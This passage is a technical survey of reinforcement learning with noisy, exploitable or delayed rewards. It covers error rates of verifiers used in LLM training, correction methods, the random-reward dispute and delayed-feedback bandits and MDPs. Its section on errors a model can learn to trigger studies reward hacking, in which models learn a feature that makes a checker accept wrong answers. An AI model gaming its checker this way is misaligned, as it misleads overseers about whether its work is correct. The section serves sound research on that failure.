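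If the checker's errors are random and depend only on whether an answer is correct, the average observed reward is again FP + J × r, where r is the answer's true reward. The group's mean observed reward averages FP + J × m, where m is the group's mean true reward. Subtracting one from the other gives

(FP + J × r) − (FP + J × m) = J × (r − m).

Centring the reward cancels the false positive rate, and the result is on average the correct centred reward multiplied by J. Differences in answer length cause no problem here, because each answer gets only one reward.

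Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much the checker's errors reduce the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers. In a large group, this difference is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Take FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.3, so that J = 0.6. If half of the answers are correct, the errors reduce the difference from 2 to 1.22, or by about 39%, close to the 40% reduction from J alone. If only a tenth are correct, they reduce it from 3.33 to 1.64, or by about 51%, because they also increase σ.

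### Rate or fate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this difference to predict the course of training. Let p be the probability that the model's answer to a prompt is wrong, and η the step size. In the simplest version of their model, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards 0, however noisy the checker is. If J is 0, p shows no systematic change, and if J is negative, p rises towards 1. When J is positive, random errors therefore change how fast the model learns but not the value p approaches, provided that the model sometimes answers correctly at the start.

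The prediction changes if training includes a KL penalty, a common term that keeps the model close to its starting version. The error probability then settles between 0 and its starting value, and it stays closer to the starting value when J is smaller, so noise also lowers the final accuracy.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5, but their equation implies a much greater slowdown late in training. With a perfect checker, σ shrinks as the model improves, which keeps the advantages large, but false negatives stop σ from shrinking. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3, reducing the model's error probability from 50% to 1% takes slightly more than four times as long as with a perfect checker. Reducing it to 0.01% takes about 38 times as long, although 1/J is only 1.7.

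They tested the predictions on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, by randomly reversing the pass/fail results of unit tests on Python problems. They trained the model on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty. Before training, it solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

| FP | FN | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
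| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J correctly predicts the direction in every row. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one. The model collapsed surprisingly fast at J = −0.1, given how little it gained at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model writes longer answers, some of which exceed the length limit and count as wrong. That would add false negatives and lower J further.

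The two runs at J = 0.3 differ because false positives did more damage than false negatives. The early stage of training explains this better than the late-stage learning rates do. Rad and colleagues say the result supports those rates, but the rates favour the run without false negatives, which did worse. Early on, when only 13% of answers are correct, more than 80% of the answers accepted at FP = 0.7 are wrong. The difference J/σ is then 0.68, compared with 1.55 for the checker that makes only false negatives. In groups of eight, the second checker's difference is still larger, but only by about a quarter. All the runs stayed in this early stage, since none solved more than 21% of the problems.

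### How often real checkers err

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of checker errors and found that different checkers tend to err in different directions. Rule-based checkers, which extract the final answer and compare it with the reference, err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

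In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Most often, these had been rejected because they used a different language, format or notation from the reference. Acceptance rates also depend on the checker's settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of reference answers, rewritten in mathematically equal forms.

Unit tests tend to accept some incorrect programs, because a limited set of tests can miss a bug. The original tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, accept 15.3% of the programs that a longer test suite rejects, though on inspection only about half of these programs are wrong. SWE-bench Verified uses real software repairs, and for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, a deliberate search found a wrong repair that passed the tests. Tests written by a language model can also reject correct programs. In one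 study, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the reference repair.

Language models that act as judges also tend to accept too many wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule-based checker with a language model judge on a model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

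These counts are shares of all 500 answers, not error rates, but they still put a limit on J. If c is the share of correct answers, the judge's J is

1 − 0.162/c − 0.336/(1 − c),

which is at most 0.04 for any value of c. On these answers, the judge was hardly better than guessing. Other model-based checkers are stricter. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepts only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejects 39.2% of correct ones, which gives a J of 0.59.

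Most of these rates were measured on fixed sets of answers, but a model's answers change during training. One judge that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A checker with a high J before training could therefore have a much lower one later, though the evidence comes mainly from judges tested outside training.

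### Training on deliberately corrupted verdicts

Several research teams have deliberately corrupted a checker to test how much error is tolerable in training. Gupta and Joshi report the results of Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed every verdict for some questions, and of Plesner and colleagues (2026), who compared reversing the verdicts on whole groups of answers with reversing them on single answers. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) reversed single verdicts at random on several models. Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers.

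| Study | Model or task | Corruption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40% of questions | 72.0%, against 75.9% without errors |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 30% of questions | Collapse |
| Plesner and colleagues | Code | Up to 15% of groups | Within 2 points of the clean run |
| Plesner and colleagues | Code | 10% of single answers | 3.0 to 4.7 points lower |
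| El Mansouri and colleagues | Several models | Random single answers | 0.2 to 30.7 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Five mathematics benchmarks | The model's own mistakes as references, 10% of labels | 1.5 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Five mathematics benchmarks | The same, 100% of labels | 9.8 points lower |

Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% even with the verdicts reversed for 40% of questions, which leaves a J of only 0.2. At 50%, where J is 0, it learned nothing. Both results fit the analysis by Rad and colleagues, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a J of 0.4, where the analysis predicts only slower learning.

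Plesner and colleagues' comparison is also hard to explain by J alone, since reversing the verdicts on 10% of answers did more damage than reversing them for 15% of groups. One likely reason is that only single reversals affect unanimous groups. If all eight answers are correct, reversing the whole group gives eight zeros and no update, the same as without the error. Reversing one verdict gives the rejected answer an advantage of −2.65 and the others 0.38, which is pure noise. When 10% of single verdicts are reversed, more than half of the unanimous groups of eight receive such noise.

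El Mansouri and colleagues' results vary widely, partly because of their training method. They used a fixed number of passes over the data and a KL penalty, which limits how far a noisy run can recover. They also left out clipping, a standard limit on how much an update can change the probability of an answer. Adding it back raised the noisy runs' scores by about 6 points in a short test, so the largest losses may not be typical.

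Wrong reference answers are harmful when they match mistakes the model tends to make. Suppose three of eight answers are correct, three share the same mistake and two are wrong in other ways. If the reference is a wrong number that none of the answers give, the checker rejects all eight and the problem has no effect on training. If the reference is the shared mistake, the three answers that contain it get an advantage of 1.29 and the correct ones get −0.77, so training reinforces the mistake. Zhu and Kang tested a different kind of error from Lv and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

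Noisy rewards may do damage that accuracy on the training task doesn't show. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics with noisy rewards, then tested it on general knowledge. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. Training with clean rewards left the score at 73.9%.

The evidence covers few kinds of model. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and the models rarely have more than 32 billion parameters.

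### Backward and forward corrections

Cai and colleagues propose two ways to adjust the learner's updates using known error rates. One, the backward correction, replaces each observed reward r̃ with (r̃ − FP)/J, the surrogate reward for binary errors.

In ordinary GRPO, this replacement would have no effect. Suppose FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, and the checker accepts one of four answers. The observed rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 become 1.29, −0.14, −0.14 and −0.14. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation then gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58, the same as for the observed rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the current group's standard deviation.

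The forward correction multiplies the update for each answer by a weight, which is FN if the checker accepted the answer and FN − 1 if it rejected it. With the same rates, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8:

- A correct answer has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.
- A wrong answer has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J.

On average, the update acts only on wrong answers, making them less likely. Correct answers become more likely as a result, because the probabilities must add up to 1. This method needs only the false negative rate, and it avoids the division by J that makes the backward correction unstable when J is small.

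When J is positive, uncorrected rewards already give the right average update direction, and neither correction changes it. The forward weight is the observed reward minus a constant, 1 − FN, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such a constant has no average effect in the idealised case. Their backward correction also subtracts the mean of the other answers' rewards, which cancels FP and leaves the uncorrected difference divided by J. Dividing by J makes the step larger.

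Any benefit must therefore come from practical details, such as the size of individual updates, clipping and the balance with the KL penalty. The published comparisons don't include a run that omits both the division by the standard deviation and the correction, so it is unclear how much the error rates contribute.

In tests with a real checker, Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training. A small language model, TinyV, rechecked a random tenth of the answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 40 answers and rejects 60, and TinyV overturns one of the six rejections it rechecks. The estimate is then ten false negatives among 50 correct answers, a rate of 0.2. This assumes that the rule-based checker accepts no wrong answers and that TinyV's verdicts are correct. The table gives the average share of problems solved at the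 first attempt on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Judge only | Rule with rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

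The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. Given eight attempts at each problem, two of the four models did slightly worse with the correction. Training on the judge's verdicts gave the worst results for every model and left Llama worse than before training. Rechecking without the correction lowered the average for three models, although it was meant to restore rewards that the rule-based checker had wrongly withheld. TinyV may have introduced its own false positives, and Gupta and Joshi note that its false positive rate is unreported.

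The gains were much larger with artificial errors that depended on an answer's format. FP was 0.2, and FN was 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without a correction, but reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. J was positive for every format, so the analysis of random errors would have predicted an improvement even without a correction.

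The backward correction worked less well when Cai and colleagues gave it error rates that were too high, because this made the denominator too small. The forward correction was much less sensitive to a wrong estimate, but it failed on labels drawn from the model's own mistakes, even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi report that only rechecking the labels solved that problem. They also found no test of either correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

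### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A checker may accept any answer with a certain feature, even if the feature is unrelated to correctness. The model can then learn to produce that feature, much as an agent in a corrupt reward MDP learns to seek out a corrupt state.

The checker's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to the danger. Suppose 1% of a model's wrong answers have the feature that makes the checker accept them, and the checker makes no other errors, so FP is 0.01 and J is 0.99. An answer with the feature always gets a reward of 1, so it has a positive advantage in every group where the checker rejects another answer, and training makes the feature more common. Once every answer has the feature, all rewards are equal and all advantages are 0, so the checker gives no signal that could reverse the change.

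Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Egashira and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in the checkers for arithmetic tasks. With a reliable checker, the model solved 85.6% of the problems. One planted error reduced this to 0.6%, and with another, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A third error had little effect because the checker accepted the feature only half the time. The damage depended on how much reward the feature added and how often the model produced it at the start of training. Random errors in the same tasks mostly just delayed learning.

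Similar failures occur without planted errors. In one experiment with a judge that returned yes-or-no verdicts, training collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems. Training the judge further on known triggers cut its false positives from an average of 655 per run to 42 and prevented the collapses. A new search still found triggers that the improved judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

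Occasionally using a trusted checker also helps. Egashira and colleagues found that with a trusted check every ten steps, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a trusted check every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the feature.

Repeatable errors are less dangerous when the model cannot learn to exploit them. In a study of incomplete unit tests on MBPP, false positives raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. The false positives did not become more common over 800 training steps.

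### The dispute over random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2026) improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Random rewards are unrelated to correctness, so J is 0 and the model should have learned nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's release.

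Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which they argue strengthens habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which helps it solve problems. Clipping could favour common choices like this one. If it stops an update from raising a probability by more than 20%, a choice with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A choice with probability 0.9 never reaches the limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Random rewards push both choices up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off more of the rare choice's increases.

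Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue instead that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for only 3.8%. On a new benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Random rewards may therefore have helped Qwen recall answers without improving its reasoning.

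*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) disputes that clipping explains the gains from random rewards, because the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal. It also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, which counts against an explanation based only on Qwen's training data. It proposes instead that stronger models benefit more from random rewards.

The experiments with corrupted verdicts also suggest that using a Qwen model is not enough to produce the effect. Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points on code at J = 0 in Rad and colleagues' runs, and Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when Lv and colleagues reversed half the verdicts. However, Shao and colleagues used the mathematics version of Qwen, and their tasks and algorithms were also different. The memorisation result is the most direct evidence in the dispute, but it doesn't explain gains in other model families.

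The dispute also affects how to interpret experiments with noisy checkers. When a Qwen2.5-Math model improves on MATH-500, the checker may have contributed little to the improvement. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend including a comparison run with random rewards, testing models from more than one family, and using test problems published after the model's training data were collected.

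## Rewards that arrive late

With feedback delay, a reward exists but has not yet reached the learner, so the learner has to keep acting without it. For example, an advertising system has to choose adverts for many other users while it waits to see whether one user clicks.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) gives a general model of delayed rewards. In round t, the learner takes an action, and the environment generates a reward rₜ and a delay τₜ. The learner receives the pair (t, rₜ) at the end of round t + τₜ. The time stamp t lets the learner match each reward to its action, even if several rewards arrive together or out of order. If the problem has states, the learner still sees the current state before it acts.

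The cost of delay depends mainly on how many rewards are outstanding at once. With a constant delay of 100 rounds, 100 rewards are outstanding at any time after the start. With independent random delays from one distribution, the average number outstanding is at most the mean delay, however long some delays are. Suppose 99% of rewards arrive immediately and 1% take 10,000 rounds. The mean delay is 100, and after 10,000 rounds only about 100 rewards are missing. Joulani and colleagues also bound the expected peak over T rounds by

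E[τ] + 2 log T + √(4 E[τ] log T) + 1,

which is about 180 for a mean delay of 100 and T = 10,000.

### A queue for each arm

If each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, a learner can reuse any bandit algorithm designed for immediate rewards. In Joulani and colleagues' method, the learner keeps a queue of unused rewards for each arm. When the algorithm chooses an arm, the learner gives the algorithm a reward from that arm's queue. If the queue is empty, the learner pulls the arm in the real environment until one of its rewards arrives.

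Suppose there are two arms, A and B, and a constant delay of three rounds. The base algorithm selects A, so the learner pulls A in rounds 1 to 4, and the reward from round 1 arrives at the end of round 4. The base algorithm then selects B, and the learner pulls B in rounds 5 to 8. Meanwhile, the rewards from the other three pulls of A arrive and join A's queue. If the base algorithm then goes back to A, the learner can immediately return a queued reward for each of its next three selections of A.

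The base algorithm cannot tell that it is receiving old rewards, because one reward from an arm is statistically as good as another. This requires the delays to be independent of the rewards. The real learner pulls each arm more often than the base algorithm requests it, but the excess is never larger than the peak number of outstanding rewards for that arm, Gᵢ*. If arm i is worse than the best arm by Δᵢ, then

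regret ≤ regret of the base algorithm without delay + Σ Δᵢ E[Gᵢ*].

The delay therefore adds a loss of reward that hardly grows with the number of rounds. Joulani and colleagues prove the same added loss for a simpler method without queues, which applies the standard UCB1 algorithm to the rewards that have arrived. UCB1 pulls the arm with the highest plausible average.

The sum over arms makes this bound larger than necessary. With ten arms and a constant delay of 100, each of the nine inferior arms could have 100 rewards outstanding, so the extra regret in the bound could reach 900 if each is worse than the best arm by 1. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) reduces the extra regret to the peak number of outstanding rewards times the average gap, apart from a factor of log K for K arms. Its learner divides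 pulls equally among the arms that could still be best, so the outstanding pulls are spread over good and bad arms. For rewards between 0 and 1, the extra regret is then about 100 at most, ignoring the logarithm. No learner can do much better in general, because it has to make the first 100 or so pulls without any information.

### Rewards chosen by an adversary

The queue method fails if an adversary sets the rewards in advance and can change them from round to round. The reward that arm A gave in round 5 may then have no relation to the one it gives in round 105. Joulani and colleagues instead run several copies of an algorithm designed for adversarial rewards. Each round goes to a copy that is not waiting for a reward, or to a new copy if all are waiting. Each copy therefore receives its reward before it chooses again, but it learns from only a share of the rounds.

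With T = 10,000 rounds, K = 10 arms and a constant delay of 100, the learner needs 101 copies of the algorithm, and each plays about 99 rounds. If the algorithm's regret without delay is of order √(KT), that is about 316. The copies' total regret is of order √(101 × KT), or about 3,180, so the delay multiplies the regret by about ten.

With later algorithms, delay again only adds a term to the regret, which is of order √(KT) + √D, where D is the sum of all delays. Here D is 1,000,000, so the delay adds about 1,000. The table compares this with the regret that delay adds when the reward distributions are fixed, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

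| Rounds | Undelayed term, √(KT) | Added by delay, fixed distributions | Added by delay, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 316 | up to 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,162 | up to 100 | 10,000 |

When reward distributions are fixed, delay accounts for a shrinking share of the regret as learning continues, but that share stays the same when an adversary chooses the rewards and the delay is constant.

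The following construction shows why √D is unavoidable. The adversary divides the 10,000 rounds into 99 blocks of 101 rounds. In each block it picks one of two arms at random to give 1 in every round, while the other gives 0. The first reward from a block arrives only after the block ends, so the learner can only guess and earns half the possible reward on average. Over 99 random blocks, one arm will typically give 1 in more than half the blocks, by a margin of order √99, and each of those extra blocks adds 101 to its total reward. The regret is therefore of order 101 × √99, or about 1,000.

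A few extremely late rewards don't have to dominate the regret bound, because the learner can ignore them. If 100 rewards each arrive 9,000 rounds late, they add 900,000 to the total delay D and up to 949 to √D. Ignoring them adds at most 100 to the regret.

The learner may not know whether the rewards come from fixed distributions. The algorithm of Schlisselberg and colleagues starts by assuming that they do and eliminates arms that look inferior, but still pulls them occasionally. If the eliminated arms' rewards improve too much, or the averages of the remaining arms change more than chance would explain, it switches to an algorithm for adversarial rewards. Its regret is the best possible in both settings, up to logarithmic factors.

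### Learning from similar actions

In many applications, a reward for one action also gives information about others. A linear bandit describes each action by n features and assumes that its average reward is a weighted sum of them. In earlier work on this problem, delay added regret of order n^(3/2) × E[τ], where E[τ] is the expected delay. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) removes the dependence on n from this term when delays don't depend on the rewards. The learner works in phases, each ending when enough rewards have arrived to rule out some actions. Standard experimental designs sample certain actions very rarely, so a learner could wait a long time for their rewards. The paper shows how to give every sampled action a reasonable share of the pulls with little loss of accuracy.

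*Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (Moghimi, Jose and Moothedath, 2025) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. The bound again has a separate delay term, which depends on the mean delay and grows only logarithmically with T. The proof requires an extremely wide network and a delay distribution without a heavy tail. The experiments used real data (images of handwritten digits and descriptions of mushrooms) but artificial delays.

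### Late episodes in MDPs

In an episodic MDP, both the rewards and the states the agent visited can arrive late. For example, a wearable device may run a policy on its own and later send its records to the server that updates the policy. *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2021) studies this problem with independent random delays that have a finite mean. The queue method doesn't work here, because identifying which rewards are still on their way requires a record of the states visited in the episode, which the server doesn't have yet.

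Optimistic algorithms use an exploration bonus that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits to a state. With delays, the algorithm can count only the visits whose feedback has arrived, so the bonus stays high for longer and the agent may explore the same state again unnecessarily.

*Active updating* recalculates the policy whenever new records arrive. *Lazy updating* waits until the recorded visits to some state and action, at some step of the episode, have grown by a factor of 1 + 1/α. For an MDP with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the regret of lazy updating is of order

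(1 + 1/α) × (bound without delay) + H²SA E[τ] / log(1 + 1/α),

where E[τ] is the mean delay in episodes. The delay term follows from counting. The visit counts can grow by a fixed factor only a limited number of times, so the number of policy updates is about HSA, ignoring logarithms. About E[τ] episodes are outstanding at each update, and each can lose at most H.

The parameter α trades one term against the other. With α = 1, the first term doubles and the delay term has a factor of 1.4. With α = 10, the first term rises by 10%, but the factor in the delay term is 10.5.

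If the states arrive on time and only the rewards are late, the learner can apply these methods to its reward estimates alone. Howson and colleagues prove for one algorithm, UCRL2, that the delay term then falls to HSA E[τ]. With 30 steps per episode, this is 30 times smaller than in the general case, so most of the general delay term comes from late information about transitions. Their main theorems assume the rewards are known, though they say extending them to unknown rewards is straightforward.

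They tested the methods on a chain of up to 30 states with a reward only at the far end. An agent that explores inefficiently needs at least 2³⁰ episodes to learn the longest chain. Regret rose linearly with the mean delay, as the theory predicts. Active updating did best, although its bound is weaker, and lazy updating with a large α was almost as good. Lazy updating with α = 1 did worse but was the least sensitive to the delay distribution. Both methods beat an earlier one that starts with a fixed exploration phase, even though the researchers told that method the maximum delay.

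### MDPs with adversarial costs

Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, allow an adversary to choose a different cost function for every episode, as well as the delays. A cost is a negative reward. The transition probabilities are unknown but stay the same. Their algorithm, Delayed OPPO, works as follows:

1. The agent runs its current policy for an episode.
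2. Feedback arrives from some earlier episodes. For each of them, the algorithm estimates the expected future cost Q(s, a) of every action under the policy used in that episode.
3. It multiplies the current probability of each action by exp(−ηQ(s, a)), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose two actions each have a probability of 0.5 and late feedback shows expected costs of 3 and 1. With η = 0.1, the new probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55.

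Delay is harmful because the agent acts before some updates have arrived. Each missing update would change an action's probability by a factor close to 1 − ηQ, where η is the step size and Q is at most H. Over N episodes, the resulting loss in each state is at most about ηH²(N + D). A smaller step size reduces this loss but slows learning, which adds a loss of about log(A)/η. With the step size that best balances the two, both losses grow with √(N + D).

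This bound applies if the agent eventually learns the costs of all states and actions in an episode. If it learns only the costs along its own path, the proven bound is weaker, of order (N + D)^(2/3). For a million episodes and a constant delay of 100, D is 100 million, so √D is 10,000 while D^(2/3) is about 215,000.

*Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (2022) reached regret of order √(N + D) for this harder feedback by treating each policy as an arm of a bandit. This algorithm is impractical because even a problem with two actions, ten states and five steps has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) deterministic policies. The paper also showed that a standard, more efficient algorithm achieves near-optimal regret. *Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP* (2023) obtained a regret bound whose delay term doesn't depend on the number of states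 or actions.

*Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) deliberately delays feedback in order to evaluate policies. To evaluate the policy used in an episode, an algorithm has to estimate how often that policy visits each state. Earlier methods inferred this from past episodes, in which the agent followed different policies. The new method uses later episodes instead, and keeps improving the policy in the meantime. It accepts each later episode with a probability that depends on how likely the old policy would have been to take the same actions, so that the accepted episodes look as if the old policy had produced them. This doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities. Evaluating a state-action pair that the old policy visits with probability q takes about 1/q episodes, and the algorithm treats this wait as a feedback delay.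 For pairs visited very rarely, it skips the estimate and adds an exploration bonus.

The table gives regret bounds, omitting logarithmic factors, for efficient algorithms when the agent sees only the costs along its own path. S counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur.

| Year | Regret without delay | Added by delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | S √A × N^(2/3) | H² × D^(2/3) |
| 2022 | HS √(AN) | H (SA)^(1/4) × √D |
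| 2023 | H²S √(AN) | H³ √D |
| 2026 | H^(5/2) √(SAN) | H³ √D |
| Lower bound | H √(SAN) | H √D |

The 2026 bound is the first to match the lower bound in its dependence on S, A, N and D together, but it has higher powers of H. Its undelayed term is smaller than the 2022 bound's only if S exceeds H³, which is 1,000 states for ten-step episodes. Its delay term is smaller only if SA exceeds H⁸, which is 100 million for episodes of the same length.

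### Late states are a different problem

In all these models, the policy acts on the current state, but delayed or missing state observations can limit even a fully trained policy. Suppose a fair coin is flipped at each step, and the agent earns 1 for naming the side showing. Once trained, an agent that sees the coin earns 1 per step, even if its rewards arrived a month late during training, whereas one that sees each result a step late averages 0.5, however long it trains. Liotet proves in general that a longer delay in state observation cannot raise the highest attainable return, and usually lowers it.

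The agent can treat the last state it saw, together with its actions since then, as an enlarged state. With 100 states, four actions and a constant delay of five steps, there are 100 × 4⁵ = 102,400 enlarged states. Both this number and the difficulty of planning grow exponentially with the delay. Liotet describes two alternatives. The agent can use only the last state it saw and ignore the delay, or it can learn a model to predict the current state.

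Chen and colleagues show that learning can still be efficient, because the transitions between enlarged states follow from the original one-step transitions. Their regret bound for N episodes is of order L^(5/2) √(H³SAN), where L is the smaller of the maximum delay and the episode length, and S is the original number of states, not the enlarged one. As in their work on lost observations, they measure regret against the best policy that has the same late information, so an agent that always earns 0.5 per step in the coin example would have no regret.

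### Delays that depend on the reward

The queue method requires delays to be independent of rewards. If good outcomes arrive sooner than bad ones, early averages are too high. Suppose arm A gives 1 with probability 0.4, arm B gives 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. The learner alternates between them, pulling each arm 100 times in the first 200 rounds. A's ones and B's zeros arrive immediately, while A's zeros and B's ones take 200 rounds to arrive. The table shows the expected number of arrivals.

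| Pulls of each arm | Observed average of A | Observed average of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| True average | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A learner that eliminated an arm after 200 pulls would discard the better arm. The bias from delay fades because every delayed reward eventually arrives, unlike rewards that are withheld because of their size.

The learner can protect itself by counting the missing rewards. After 200 pulls of each arm, A has 80 ones and 60 rewards outstanding, so its average over those pulls must be between 0.40 and 0.70, and B's between 0.25 and 0.50. These ranges overlap, so the learner should keep both arms. After 2,000 pulls of each, the ranges are 0.40 to 0.43 for A and 0.475 to 0.50 for B, so B is clearly ahead, apart from ordinary sampling error.

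For ordinary bandits, the added regret is at most of the order of the largest mean delay of any arm. Schlisselberg and colleagues (2026) credit this result to the bandit study by Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues. For linear bandits, Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that the added regret is larger by a factor of about √n, where n is the number of features, and that no algorithm can avoid this factor. Actions in a linear bandit share weights, so a biased sample of one action's rewards also distorts the estimates for other actions.

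Sometimes the delay reveals the reward. In network routing, a packet's travel time is both the loss and the time until the sender learns about it. If the loss is the travel time divided by a maximum of 100 rounds, a packet that hasn't arrived after 60 rounds has a loss of more than 0.6. In an ordinary bandit, the lowest possible extra regret from delay is the mean delay of the best arm, because once the learner has identified this arm, it doesn't need to wait for the others. In a linear bandit, the extra regret can be of the order of the maximum delay even if feedback from the best arm arrives immediately.

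### Purchases that have not happened yet

In online advertising, some outcomes also never arrive. An advertiser receives a message when a customer who clicked on an advert makes a purchase (a conversion), but nothing when a customer decides not to buy, so it can't tell a purchase that hasn't happened yet from no purchase. Statisticians call this censoring, where the advertiser knows only that the delay between the click and any purchase is longer than the time since the click.

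Counting a click as a failure until it leads to a purchase penalises new adverts. Suppose half of all buyers buy within a day of clicking and 95% within a week. Advert A got 1,000 clicks a week ago, and 10% of them will eventually lead to a purchase. Advert B got 1,000 clicks yesterday, and 12% of them will. On average, the advertiser will have seen 95 purchases from A and 60 from B so far, so B seems much worse.

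If the advertiser knows how long buyers take, it can correct for this. Let F(u) be the probability that a buyer has bought within time u of the click. The estimated conversion rate is

(purchases seen so far) / (sum of F(u) over all clicks, where u is the age of the click).

The estimator divides the number of visible purchases by the number of clicks, with each click weighted by the probability that a resulting purchase would already be visible. The estimate for A is 95/(1,000 × 0.95) = 10%, and for B it is 60/(1,000 × 0.5) = 12%. The estimator is unbiased because the expected number of visible purchases is the true rate times the denominator. Its standard error for B is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 if all purchases were visible. It is much less precise for very recent clicks. If only 5% of eventual buyers had bought by now, the standard error would be 4.9 points.

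The advertiser could instead wait a week after each click and count any later purchase as a failure. This requires no knowledge of F and preserves the ranking if buyers take equally long for every advert. But the advertiser learns nothing from the latest week's clicks, and the ranking can change if delays differ. If only 70% of B's buyers bought within a week, B's apparent rate would be 8.4%, below A's 9.5%. Delays can easily differ between adverts because expensive purchases often take longer to confirm.

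Estimating F from the delays seen so far makes buyers look faster than they are, because slow purchases from recent clicks are still missing. It is better to fit the conversion rate θ and the delay distribution together. The probability that a click has led to no purchase by age u is then 1 − θF(u), which covers both customers who will never buy and those who will buy later. For B after one day, this is 1 − 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.94. Of the clicks without a purchase by then, 0.06/0.94, or 6.4%, will still lead to one.

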